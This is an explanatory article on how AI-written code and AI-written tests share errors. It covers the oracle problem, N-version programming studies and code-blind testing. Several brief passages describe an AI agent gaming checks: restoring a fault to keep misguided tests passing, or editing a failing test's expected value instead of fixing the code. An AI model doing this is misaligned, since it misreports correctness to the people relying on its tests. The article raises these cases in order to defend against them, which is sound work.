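# Metamorphic and cross-model testing as a defence against correlated failures in AI-generated software

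## How code and its tests can share an error

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves correctly. Traditionally, programmers wrote the program, and they or their colleagues wrote the tests. AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running programs, can now do both alone, and the person who receives the software sees a list of passing tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the agent interprets the task description, writes the code, writes and runs tests, repairs whatever fails, and declares the result ready for release.

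When an AI agent writes both the code and its tests, passing tests are weaker evidence that the code is correct. If the agent misunderstood the task, the code and the tests may contain the same misunderstanding, and the tests then pass. One defence is cross-model testing, in which a different model writes the tests. Another is metamorphic testing, which checks a rule linking the outputs of two or more runs and so does not need a known right answer. For instance, adding a filter to a search should never produce more results.

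### Specifications, tests and oracles

A *specification* states what a program should do. It can be a long formal document or one sentence typed into a chat window, and both the code and the tests should start from it. A test combines an input with a way of judging the output, called the *test oracle*. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle as "a procedure that distinguishes between the correct and incorrect behaviors" of the system under test. The oracle is usually an expected value entered by the test's author. It can also be an earlier version of the program, a second program written by someone else for the same task, a general property that every output must have (property-based tests check these on many generated inputs), or a person looking at the screen.

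Test inputs are comparatively easy to generate. Barr and colleagues point to nearly four decades of research on generating them automatically, but none of those advances determines what the output should be. The difficulty of knowing the correct output for a given input is called the *oracle problem*. It is worst for programs that people write because nobody knows the answer yet. It is far milder for a shop's price calculation, but somebody still has to work out the right figure. A model writing tests can derive that figure from the specification, or it can work out what the code will return and record that as the expected output.

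A test's expected value checks the code only if it comes from the specification. William Howden, in a 1981 survey quoted by the testing site DevelopSense, called the oracle an "external mechanism" for checking output, and "external" is the important word. Barr and colleagues define the standard precisely using an ideal oracle, the *ground truth*, which always gives the right answer but which nobody has except in trivial cases. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct by the ground truth, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle misses faults, while an incomplete one produces *false alarms*, which are test failures on correct code. An oracle that shares the code's mistake has both defects on the same input, because it accepts the wrong output and would reject the right one.

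### A discount with the wrong boundary

Suppose a shop's specification reads: "Orders of 10 items or more get 5% off." An AI model writes this function in Python:

```python
def total(quantity, unit_price):
    if quantity > 10:
        return quantity * unit_price * 0.95
    return quantity * unit_price
```

The comparison should be `>=`. As written, the code charges full price to a customer who orders exactly ten items. The same model then writes three tests with items at $20 each. It applies the same "more than 10" rule in the tests, so it enters $200 as the expected total for ten items.

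| Items ordered | Correct total | Program's total | Total in the model's test | Result of the model's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $180 | $180 | $180 | passes |
| 10 | $190 | $200 | $200 | passes |
| 11 | $209 | $209 | $209 | passes |

All three tests pass, and line coverage, the proportion of the program's lines that run during the tests, is 100%. The orders of nine and eleven items already run every line, so coverage was 100% before the model wrote the test for ten. It would stay at 100% if somebody corrected the expected value from $200 to $190, even though the test would then fail. Line coverage cannot reveal the wrong expected value because it only measures which lines run.

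The vocabulary for this distinction comes from a model of testing. *Faults, Errors, Failures* (Praphamontripong, 2026), a set of slides for a University of Virginia course, introduces the model with the same mistake, `>` in place of `>=`. A fault is the defect in the source code, and four conditions must hold before anyone observes a failure. The test must reach the faulty code, running that code must put the program into a wrong internal state, the wrong state must propagate to the output, and the tester must look at the part of the output that is wrong. Earlier versions of the model had only the first three conditions. According to *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019), Li and Offutt added the fourth because the oracle in an automated test must reveal the failure.

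Every call to `total` reaches the comparison, but the comparison gives the wrong result only when the quantity is ten. Even then the output can be correct, since ten free samples at $0 total $0 with or without a discount. At $20 an item, the program returns $200 instead of $190. A test that uses this order *triggers* the fault, because its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. To *detect* the fault, the test's oracle must also report the difference. The model's test for ten items triggers the fault but doesn't detect it, because the expected total is wrong too. If the model had tested only nine and eleven items, no test would have triggered the fault, and adding more inputs could have fixed that. But more inputs can't correct a wrong expected value. A thousand more orders of ten items would all pass if each expected total were computed by the same "more than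 10" rule.

A worse problem arises when someone corrects the comparison, because the test for ten items then fails on correct code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, call tests "misguided" if they pass on the faulty version and fail on the fixed one. An agent told to keep all tests passing could reasonably respond by restoring the fault.

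A test would have caught the error in the original program if its author had taken the expected total for ten items, $190, from the shop's sentence. Comparison with a second program would also have exposed the error if that program used `>=`, but a disagreement between $190 and $200 does not show which program is wrong, so somebody has to go back to the specification. Testing a relation between outputs is less certain to catch the error. The faulty function satisfies the rule that doubling the unit price doubles the total. It breaks the rule that ten items and eleven items cost the same per item ($20 against $19), but only a tester who had read the threshold correctly would think of writing that rule.

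### Three routes to the same mistake

In *self-testing*, the model that wrote the code also writes its tests. Long before AI, people objected to programmers testing their own code, because a programmer who has misunderstood the requirement will probably carry the misunderstanding into the tests. For this reason, Purdue University's *The Art of Software Testing*, a summary of testing principles, advises programmers to avoid testing their own programs where possible.

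*Correlated failure* means that two programs, or a program and its tests, go wrong on the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose a model gets one boundary in ten wrong when it writes code and one in ten wrong when it writes tests. If these errors were independent, the code and tests would both be wrong on the same boundary about once in a hundred. If the tests come from the same interpretation as the code, the figure is closer to one in ten. Cross-model testing assumes that a second model will make its errors in different places. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, insists that independence in this sense is a property of a pair, so one tester may be independent of one author and correlated with another. Whether cross-model testing works therefore depends on why the two would fail together, and there are three different reasons.

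One source of shared error is an ambiguous specification. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) count a requirement as ambiguous for code generation only if it has two plausible readings that call for different outputs on some input. They sort these ambiguities into four types.

- **Lexical:** a word has several meanings. A "pattern" to search for may be a literal piece of text or a regular expression.
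- **Syntactic:** the grammar allows several readings. In "sort the list and return the unique elements in it", the "it" may be the sorted list or the original.
- **Semantic:** a whole phrase has several meanings. Removing duplicate occurrences from 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 may leave 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or only 1, 3, 5.
- **Vagueness:** a necessary detail is missing. "The product of the digits" of 3526 is 180 if all digits count and 15 if the customer had only the odd ones in mind.

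The shop's rule is clear about the number ten but unclear about the word "items". Ten identical pens are ten units but a single line on the order form. A human developer might ask the shop which it means. A model typically returns one program without asking, and so chooses a reading. A second author who has never seen that program may well choose the same one. If both choose the wrong one, nothing in the code or the tests can expose the mistake, because the rule's wording fits both readings. The defence is the requirement's owner, who has the authority to say what the shop wants. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct. Ghanem likewise assigns errors in the specification to its owner, since they pass every check on the program.

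Tests can at least help reveal ambiguities in a request. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and shows the user the resulting examples. Asked for the elements that two lists share, it shows that 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 could give 2, 2. A user who rejects that answer has made clear that duplicates should be removed. If all the candidates interpret the request the same way, TiCoder won't find the ambiguity.

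Authors can also misread a clear specification in the same way because they learned from the same material. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) traces this concern to older work on human teams, where programmers with a common training background, programming language or set of reference texts tend towards the same misinterpretations. For language models, the common background is largely the training data. Ghanem argues that a model should be a poor judge of its own habits, because it assigns a low probability of error to the faulty patterns it tends to produce, and so tends not to flag them. Sion and April point out that starting a fresh session does not remove the habit, since two copies of one model have the same training data and inductive biases (built-in leanings towards some solutions over others).

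The defence here is another author, and its value depends on how much that author differs from the first. According to Ghanem, two models may share training data, ancestry (one may descend from the other, or both from a third), the procedure and vendor behind their later training, and the tools and prompts around them. Changing vendor alters the later training and perhaps the ancestry, but much of the public code in the training data usually stays the same. A person, or a deterministic tool such as a static analyser, differs more from a language model than a second model does, though people also share habits and an analyser covers only certain classes of fault.

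The remaining way for code and its tests to share an error is for the tester to read the code and take its behaviour for the intended behaviour. This can happen without ambiguity or common training. Language models are vulnerable to it because they generate text piece by piece, each piece conditioned on what came before. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) observe in *On the risk of coding before testing* that faulty code therefore becomes part of the context from which the model writes the tests. Zhao and colleagues give an example from a widely used Java library. A method should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents, whatever type of object holds them. The faulty version returns false when it compares a plain string with a "string builder" holding the same three letters. A model shown the faulty code writes a test asserting that the two are unequal.

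Some test generators deliberately take their expected results from the code's current behaviour. This is the right oracle for a regression test, which records what the program does today so that later changes show up, but it cannot reveal a fault that is already there. A *code-blind test*, whose author works from the specification and never sees the code, is the defence when the aim is to find existing faults. Sion and April also withhold the builder's tests and written rationale from the test author, because these can pass on the same misreading. Testing a relation between outputs offers some protection too, since it contains no single expected value for the tester to copy. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) presents checking general rules as a way out of a "cycle of self-deception", in which a model repeats its logical biases when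 it refines its own work.

Each defence has most of its force against one route and leaves gaps on the others:

| Defence | Ambiguous specification | Similar training and habits | Copying from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-blind tests | Shows up only if the tester happens to choose the other reading | Remains if the same model writes both | Removed |
| Another author | Shows up only if the two authors choose different readings | Reduced, as far as the authors differ | Remains if the tester reads the code |
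| A relation between outputs | Remains, unless the relation separates the readings | Reduced, though the choice of relation can go wrong too | Reduced, unless the tester takes the relation from the code |
| The requirement's owner | Settled, once the question comes up | Caught where the owner checks the expected values | Caught where the owner checks the expected values |

Choosing who writes the tests is therefore a separate decision from choosing what the test writer is shown. In the shop's case, another vendor's model may still enter $200 for ten items if it has just read `quantity > 10`. The original model may enter $190 if it starts a new session with only the shop's sentence.

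## How often different models make the same mistake

A second model can catch the first one's mistakes only on tasks where it doesn't make the same mistakes. Overall accuracy scores can't show which tasks those are, because two models can each be right most of the time and still fail on the same few tasks.

### How shared difficulty lets flaws through

Ghanem describes the problem with two probabilities for each task. One, written b, is the chance that the author's code for that task contains a flaw. The other, written t, is the chance that the tester misses the flaw if it is there. A flaw escapes when both things happen, so the average escape rate over all tasks is

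E[b·t] = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here E means the average over tasks. The product E[b]·E[t] is the escape rate we would expect if the author and tester failed independently. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the tester tends to miss mistakes on the same tasks where the author tends to make them.

Suppose that 90% of tasks are easy. On these, the author has a 2% chance of writing a flaw, and the tester would miss it 10% of the time. On the other 10%, which are hard, the author writes a flaw half the time and the tester misses it 80% of the time. Over all tasks, the author's flaw rate is 6.8% and the tester's miss rate is 17%. Multiplying the two gives a predicted rate of 1.2% of tasks with an undetected flaw. But the easy tasks contribute 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2%, and the hard ones contribute 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%. The true rate is 4.2%, about 3.6 times the prediction (Ghanem calls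 this multiple the coincident-failure ratio). The tester, whose average miss rate is 17%, misses 61% of this author's flaws because most of them are in the hard tasks.

The same author would fare very differently with other testers:

| Tester | Miss rate on easy tasks | Miss rate on hard tasks | Average miss rate | Escapes if independent | Actual escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tester above | 10% | 80% | 17% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
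| Better on hard tasks | 10% | 40% | 13% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Perfect on easy tasks | 0% | 80% | 8% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Strong where the author is weak | 18% | 8% | 17% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The tester that is perfect on easy tasks lets through almost as many flaws as the original one, but someone who ranked testers by their average miss rate would choose it.

The formula assumes that, on any single task, the author's error does not affect the tester's. If the tester has read the code and copied its behaviour, this assumption fails and the escape rate can be even higher.

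Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled how often programs written to one specification fail together. For each input, they considered the proportion of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two of these programs are drawn at random, the chance that both fail on that input is the square of the proportion. Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the proportion across inputs. Because a variance is never negative, the two programs fail together, on average, at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult.

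Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins tossed together under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Each coin has a 40% chance of tails under one condition and a 60% chance under the other. Neither coin affects the other, and each comes up tails half the time overall, but both come up tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

The gap is far wider when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a population of programs in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and each remaining input causes at most one program in ten to fail. A majority vote needed seventeen programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas a calculation that assumed independence gave five. If more than half the population fails on some input, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong result on that input more likely.

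Two sessions of one AI model are close to two draws from the same population, so they should fail together at least as often as if their failures were independent, and usually more often. Two different models have separate difficulty profiles, and the covariance between those profiles can be negative, meaning that inputs that are harder for one tend to be easier for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory in this way to teams that deliberately use different methods. They showed that such "forced diversity" could in principle make shared failures rarer than they would be under independence, as they are for the tester in the table's last row.

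There is some evidence of this among people. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the theory to two ways of finding faults in the same program. The data came from students who looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs, 27 by reading the code and 36 by testing it. The paper used the proportion of students who missed each fault to calculate what share of the faults would survive one reader and one tester. In one program the share was 17.9%, compared with 21.7% if the reader and tester missed faults independently. In the other it was 19.9%, very slightly worse than the 19.4% expected under independence.

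The readers and testers had different weaknesses. The readers missed 70% of the faults in labels that encode a train's route, while the testers missed only 29%. On the remaining faults, the readers missed 33% and the testers 55%. Across both programs, two readers would have missed 24.4% of the faults, two testers 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. The sample was small, with sixteen planted faults, but all the participants were computer science students, so the contrast probably came more from the method of checking than from the people. Changing the kind of check may therefore add more independence than changing who does it.

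### Separately written programs, by students and by agents

The best-known measurement of shared mistakes concerns N-version programming, which means running several programs written separately from one specification and taking the majority answer. Its advocates assumed that such programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program, part of a simplified anti-missile system, had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor.

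Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

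The students came from two universities, but all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, whose ambiguities they had removed after an earlier experiment. One common fault was geometric. A program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. Several students checked whether that angle was zero and forgot that it is 180 degrees when the point lies between the other two. About half of all the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggested that programmers may simply make many of the same mistakes, or that the shared mistakes may be the subtle ones that survive debugging and testing. On either explanation, the faults that remain after an author has tested the code are more likely than average to be ones a second author would also make.

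Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with coding agents. They gave the original specification to 23 models, running in five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), and asked each for one program in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, twelve did not deliver the required program and five delivered one that crashed immediately. On the million random inputs, 27 of the 48 passing programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

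That excess, a factor of 3.7, is smaller than Knight and Leveson's factor of ten mostly because of a single bad program. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than all the others combined, so by chance alone its failures would coincide with another program's about 85 times. Without it, independent failures would produce only about 30 coincidences. The 17 Rust programs on their own failed together on 419 inputs, compared with the five expected under independence.

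Ron and colleagues also measured how closely the failures of each pair of programs matched. Their correlation is 1 if two programs fail on exactly the same inputs and close to 0 if the failures overlap no more than chance would produce. It is undefined if either program never fails. The following counts compare pairs from the same agent system with pairs from different ones:

| | Same agent system | Different agent systems |
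|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 221 | 907 |
| Pairs in which both programs failed at least once | 52 | 158 |
| Of these, failed on exactly the same inputs | 34 (65%) | 87 (55%) |
| Of these, correlation of zero or below | 6 (12%) | 50 (32%) |

Pairing programs from different agent systems made unrelated failures more common, but more than half of the comparable pairs still failed on identical inputs. In 749 of the 907 cross-system pairs, though, at least one program never failed and would have exposed any error in the other. Of the 121 perfect matches, 120 come from a single group of 16 programs with identical failures, and the other is between two further programs. No other grouping of the 21 programs that ever failed gives 121 matches. The figures therefore mostly describe one mistake that a third of the admitted programs shared.

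The mistake is another geometric error. Two of the launch conditions require the program to check whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method uses the smallest circle that contains all three points, but the faulty programs used the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an angle of more than 90 degrees, when the circumcircle is larger. For example, a circle of radius 2 contains the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 2.5. If the permitted radius is 2.2, the points fit, but a faulty program reports that they do not. Programs with this error failed on roughly 400 inputs in a million, so a batch of 200 random tests had less than a one-in-ten chance of triggering it.

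Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from weaknesses in the specification. Their fault analysis supports this only for a smaller group of errors, which concern how to compare angles under the specification's rounding rule. The specification states the circle conditions clearly, and the agents apparently used a familiar formula that does not quite fit them. Rewording the specification may not prevent such mistakes, but using a different agent system might. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, whereas every other agent system produced some faulty programs.

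To test whether voting helps despite the shared errors, Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority answer in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The bad program exaggerates this improvement, because without it a single program fails on about 173 inputs on average. The proportion that never failed rose more modestly, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. Voting removed errors that only one program made, but not the common circle error. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419, so nearly all of them must have contained two or more programs with the circle error, which outvoted any correct one.

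These experiments compare programs with each other, whereas a tester needs the right output only for the inputs it chooses, and it can choose inputs whose outputs are easy to work out. But a model that would have used the circumcircle in its own program will probably also use it to calculate the expected values.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single specification can't show how common such errors are. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, after excluding those that nearly all models solved or nearly all failed. For each problem, each model wrote five programs for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles, about 200,000 programs in all. None of the models was among the largest available, and the strongest were GPT-OSS,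 DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-4.1-mini.

The researchers kept the 59% of programs that passed three basic tests, much as a team would reject code that plainly does not work. About a third of these failed at least one later test. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, which use inputs at the limits of what the problem allows, such as the largest permitted size.

The co-failure statistic compares the number of tests that two programs both fail with the number expected by chance. If two programs each failed three out of ten tests at random, they would share 0.9 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The statistic is the actual number of shared failures minus 0.9, divided by 0.7. It is 3 if the programs fail the same three tests and about −1.3 if they share no failures. Because the calculation accounts for how many tests each program fails, two poor programs do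 not score highly just for failing often.

On the ordinary tests the average was 2.04, and 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce. On the edge cases the average was 3.39, and 72% of pairs did. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures coincide more on difficult inputs. That is plausible, but much of the increase in the average may come from there being more edge cases than ordinary tests, because the highest possible value grows with the number of tests, from 3 for ten tests to about 4.5 for 21.

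The choice of model made the largest difference. Programs from different models scored 0.36 lower on average than programs from the same model on ordinary tests, and 0.78 lower on edge cases. Which models were paired mattered even more than whether the models were different. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, scored 0.80, while two weaker models, Claude-3.0-Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, scored 2.40. Programs from the weaker pair were more correlated than the average pair's, even though the two models come from different companies.

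Changing the prompt style had almost no effect. The three styles were a plain instruction, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request for an unconventional solution. Programs written under different styles scored only 0.03 lower than programs written under the same style. Asking a model to approach the problem differently is therefore a poor substitute for using a different model.

A reviewer who sees two very different solutions has little reason to infer that they would fail on different inputs. Nogueira and colleagues measured how similar programs were in text and structure, on a scale from 0 to 1. Python programs were the least alike among the languages reported, at 0.41 compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for Java, C and C++, but pairs of Python programs had the highest co-failure score, 2.34.

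To find out what the overlap costs, the researchers simulated majority votes among three and five programs. They then divided the improvement that voting achieved by the improvement it would have achieved if the same programs had failed independently. Overall, voting realised 0.43 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.44 with five. The share depended on what the programs had in common:

| What the programs share or vary | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
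|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

With programs from a single model, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. For all twelve models, adding other models helped more than adding further copies of the same model. The best pair, again GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five.

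The absolute gains were small. The average chance of passing every test for a problem rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, and no combination with another model beat it. That last result is less discouraging for testing than for voting, because two weaker programs can outvote a correct one, while a weaker tester's mistakes are false alarms or missed flaws that don't change the program's output.

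### What the shared mistakes have in common

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 partly correct programs, from fifteen problems, to see why they failed. Where co-failure was high, the cause was usually clear. For one problem, many programs used a long loop instead of a direct calculation, and all of them ran out of time on the same large inputs. For another, programs crashed because they reserved too much memory in the same way. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow, and the strongest models wrote none of them.

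More surprisingly, programs could share a defect even on problems with low co-failure. One such problem asked whether certain values on a grid are connected, which depends on where they lie. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them worked from totals such as the grid's dimensions and ignored its layout. They failed on different tests only because each used a different rule of thumb. Half of the programs came from two models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder-v2.

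Knight and Leveson had found a milder case among their students. Two programs contained the same error about points on a straight line, but one failed on 231 inputs and the other on 37, and the first failed whenever the second did. Comparing the two would have revealed the error on the 194 inputs where only the first failed, so comparison can sometimes detect an error that programs share. But low overlap on a small set of tests is an unreliable guide to how often programs fail together, because programs with the same misconception may well do so on untested inputs.

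In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) gave 865 programming tasks from four standard benchmarks to six models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. All six models failed on 114 of the tasks. If they had failed independently within each benchmark, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 22 such tasks.

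In 45 of the 114, models had mistaken the task for a more familiar one. One task was to decide whether some selection of square brackets from a string, kept in order, forms a valid sequence with one pair nested inside another. All six models treated it as the textbook exercise of checking whether brackets balance, and their programs stopped too early. As with the circumcircle error, a well-known method was close to the right one. Other errors concerned unusual cases. For a task about converting the files in a directory, every model's program ignored files in subdirectories.

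However, the figure of 114 overstates how often the models make the same mistake. Many of the failures came from vague tasks combined with strict tests. Some programs had to guess the column names required in an output file, and others had to return a number in quotation marks. Six models that fail such a test have not necessarily made the same mistake, and the benchmark may be at fault. When two models fail the same test, a tester therefore has to check the test against the specification before counting the failure as a shared error.

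### Whether stronger models share more mistakes

Studies of general question answering suggest that the mistakes of more accurate models overlap more, which matters to a buyer who can afford two strong models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, and the answers of 349 models on a second leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% on HELM, where random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%, and 42% on the second leaderboard, where random choice would give 13%.

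Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and higher still between accurate models. On HELM, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points. Raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added more than 5 points, and the effect was greatest when both models were accurate. Using models from different companies did not always prevent shared mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

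They also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This gave models less accurate than the key model scores that were too high, because wrong answers that matched the key counted as right, and gave more accurate models scores that were too low, because right answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong. A tester with wrong expected values likewise passes programs that make the same mistake and fails correct ones.

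Kim and colleagues point to a parallel study by Goel and colleagues (2025), *Great Models Think Alike*, which also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its measure of similarity corrects for accuracy and uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer. According to Ghanem, Goel and colleagues see the finding as a reason to be cautious about using models to oversee other models.

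Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse for code. Their stronger models' failures were more distinctive and overlapped less with those of other models, although several programs from one strong model still tended to fail together. The studies conflict partly because they count different things. Suppose that two weak models both miss 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer to half of those, while two strong models both miss 4% and give the same wrong answer to 80% of those. The strong pair agrees more often when both are wrong, but it gives the same wrong answer to only 3.2% of all questions, compared with 10% for the weak pair.

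That cannot be the full explanation, because the co-failure statistic already accounts for how often each program fails. The type of task probably matters too. There are far fewer ways to get a multiple-choice question wrong than a program, and a question that two accurate models both get wrong may have an especially plausible wrong option or an error in its answer key. In the contest problems, the weaker models shared simple errors, such as the slow loops, that the stronger models avoided.

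The contest results are more relevant to choosing a model to test code, and they suggest using a second model that is itself strong. Neither set of results covers the most capable current models. Ron and colleagues used newer models than the other studies did, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but their results don't clearly match either pattern. The Codex programs had no failures, while the same circumcircle error appeared in programs from several capable agents, including one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote.

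Strong models may also share assumptions that weaker ones lack. On the hardest of the four benchmarks that Sharifloo and colleagues used, Llama-3.3-70B failed fewer tasks than any other model, although it was among the weakest on the other three. It often succeeded by taking the request literally. One task was to write a program that goes through every address in a network range. Claude Sonnet-4 left out two addresses that networking convention reserves for special purposes, while Llama included them all, as the task required. A testing model that interprets requests literally could catch such an assumption in a stronger model's code, but it would also raise false alarms when the customer wanted the convention followed.

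## Writing tests without showing the tester the code

The model that wrote a program can also write code-blind tests for it in a new session that contains the specification but none of the code. This defence is easy to set up because it changes only what the tester sees and needs no second model. The four steps are to settle the specification, write the tests in the new session, freeze them, and only then run the code.

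### Setting up the tests

A tester who can't see the code has only the specification, so any gap in it leads to a missing test or a guess. For the shop, the sentence about the discount becomes a short list of rules. Orders of ten units or more get 5% off. Ten identical pens count as ten units, even on a single line of the order form. A negative quantity is an error. The requirement's owner approves the list before anyone writes a test.

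*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measured how much such rules help tests catch bugs. Claude models wrote small Python functions from short requests that left out unusual cases. For example, the request for a function that keeps a number within a range did not mention that the lower limit might exceed the upper one. On the eight main tasks, 30 of the 48 programs had bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the code. It caught none of the 30 when given only the request, 18 when also told to cover edge cases and invalid inputs, and all 30 when given the rules. It caught 27 when the same rules were written as a single paragraph, so their content mattered far more than their layout.

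The rules also prevented false alarms. On three other tasks, the tester rejected correct code in 33% of checks without the rules and in none with them. For example, when the task was to convert a positive number into a spreadsheet column name, the tester without rules assumed that zero must produce an error, which the specification does not require.

This comparison favours the rules, because the models that wrote the code never saw them. Many of the bugs were failures to meet requirements that the models had never been given. On eight tasks where the algorithm was the hard part, none of the 45 valid programs had a bug, so the rules had nothing to catch.

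Haeri and Ghelichi also deliberately damaged the rules. When they deleted the rules about invalid input, the tests caught only 6 of the 30 bugs, though the remaining tests stayed accurate. When they added a false rule under which the bug was correct behaviour, the tests still caught all 30, because the correct rule was still on the list, but 15 of the 87 expected values were wrong. An owner reviewing such a list therefore has to check for missing rules as well as wrong ones.

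The fresh session should contain the rules and the program's public interface, which is the names and parameters a test needs to call it. For the shop, that is `total(quantity, unit_price)`. Asking for tests at the end of the coding session doesn't hide the code from the tester, because it is still in the conversation. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) also make the tester name the requirement each test comes from. Their software checks only that the tester has named one, so somebody still has to judge whether the requirement supports the test's expected value.

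The tester should report unclear points instead of guessing. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in one specification. One was whether a payment service should accept an empty retry key (the key identifies repeated requests so that the service doesn't charge the customer twice). Testers who worked from the specification raised this question in three of five runs. The model that wrote the code never raised it, and neither did a tester who read the code first. For such points, *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole codebases, suggests either making the choice an explicit requirement or relaxing the test to accept any reasonable choice.

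Freezing the tests means saving them, before they first run, where the builder cannot edit them. Otherwise, the builder could make a failing test for ten items pass by changing $190 to $200 in the test instead of correcting the code. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system in which a model revises its code and tests together. In most of the tasks the system failed, the final code passed the model's own tests but failed the benchmark's hidden ones. Sion and April also keep the tests secret so that the builder cannot write code aimed at them. When a test fails, the builder sees only the input, what the program did and which requirement that broke. The builder may object if the specification contradicts the test.

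A failed test can mean that the code is wrong, the test is wrong, or the specification doesn't settle the matter. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark of test suites that agents write from specifications, requires whoever classifies a failure to quote the relevant sentence of the specification word for word, and rejects the verdict if the quotation isn't there. The software that runs the tests needs checking too. Sion and April at first counted 323 tests as invalid, but 282 of them had failed only because the test runner called them without the arguments they needed. A builder's objection to the failures revealed the mistake.

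### Why a tester copies the code

A model that has read `quantity > 10` can take the expected total for ten items from the code instead of interpreting the specification. Nothing in the session indicates that the code is less reliable than the specification, and most code that people want tested is mostly right. Copying the code's behaviour is therefore a reasonable guess, but when that behaviour is wrong, the test expects the same wrong result and misses the bug.

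Warning the model that the code may be wrong does not solve the problem. Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues showed this with an earlier generation of models in *Scoring Verifiers* (2025). For each programming problem, they collected solutions ranging from fully correct to mostly wrong and asked models to write ten tests to rank them. The rankings were much less accurate when the prompt included one of the solutions, even with a warning that it might be incorrect. According to *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), however, earlier work by Huang and colleagues found that models shown faulty code still write some tests that expose the fault, but far fewer than models shown correct code.

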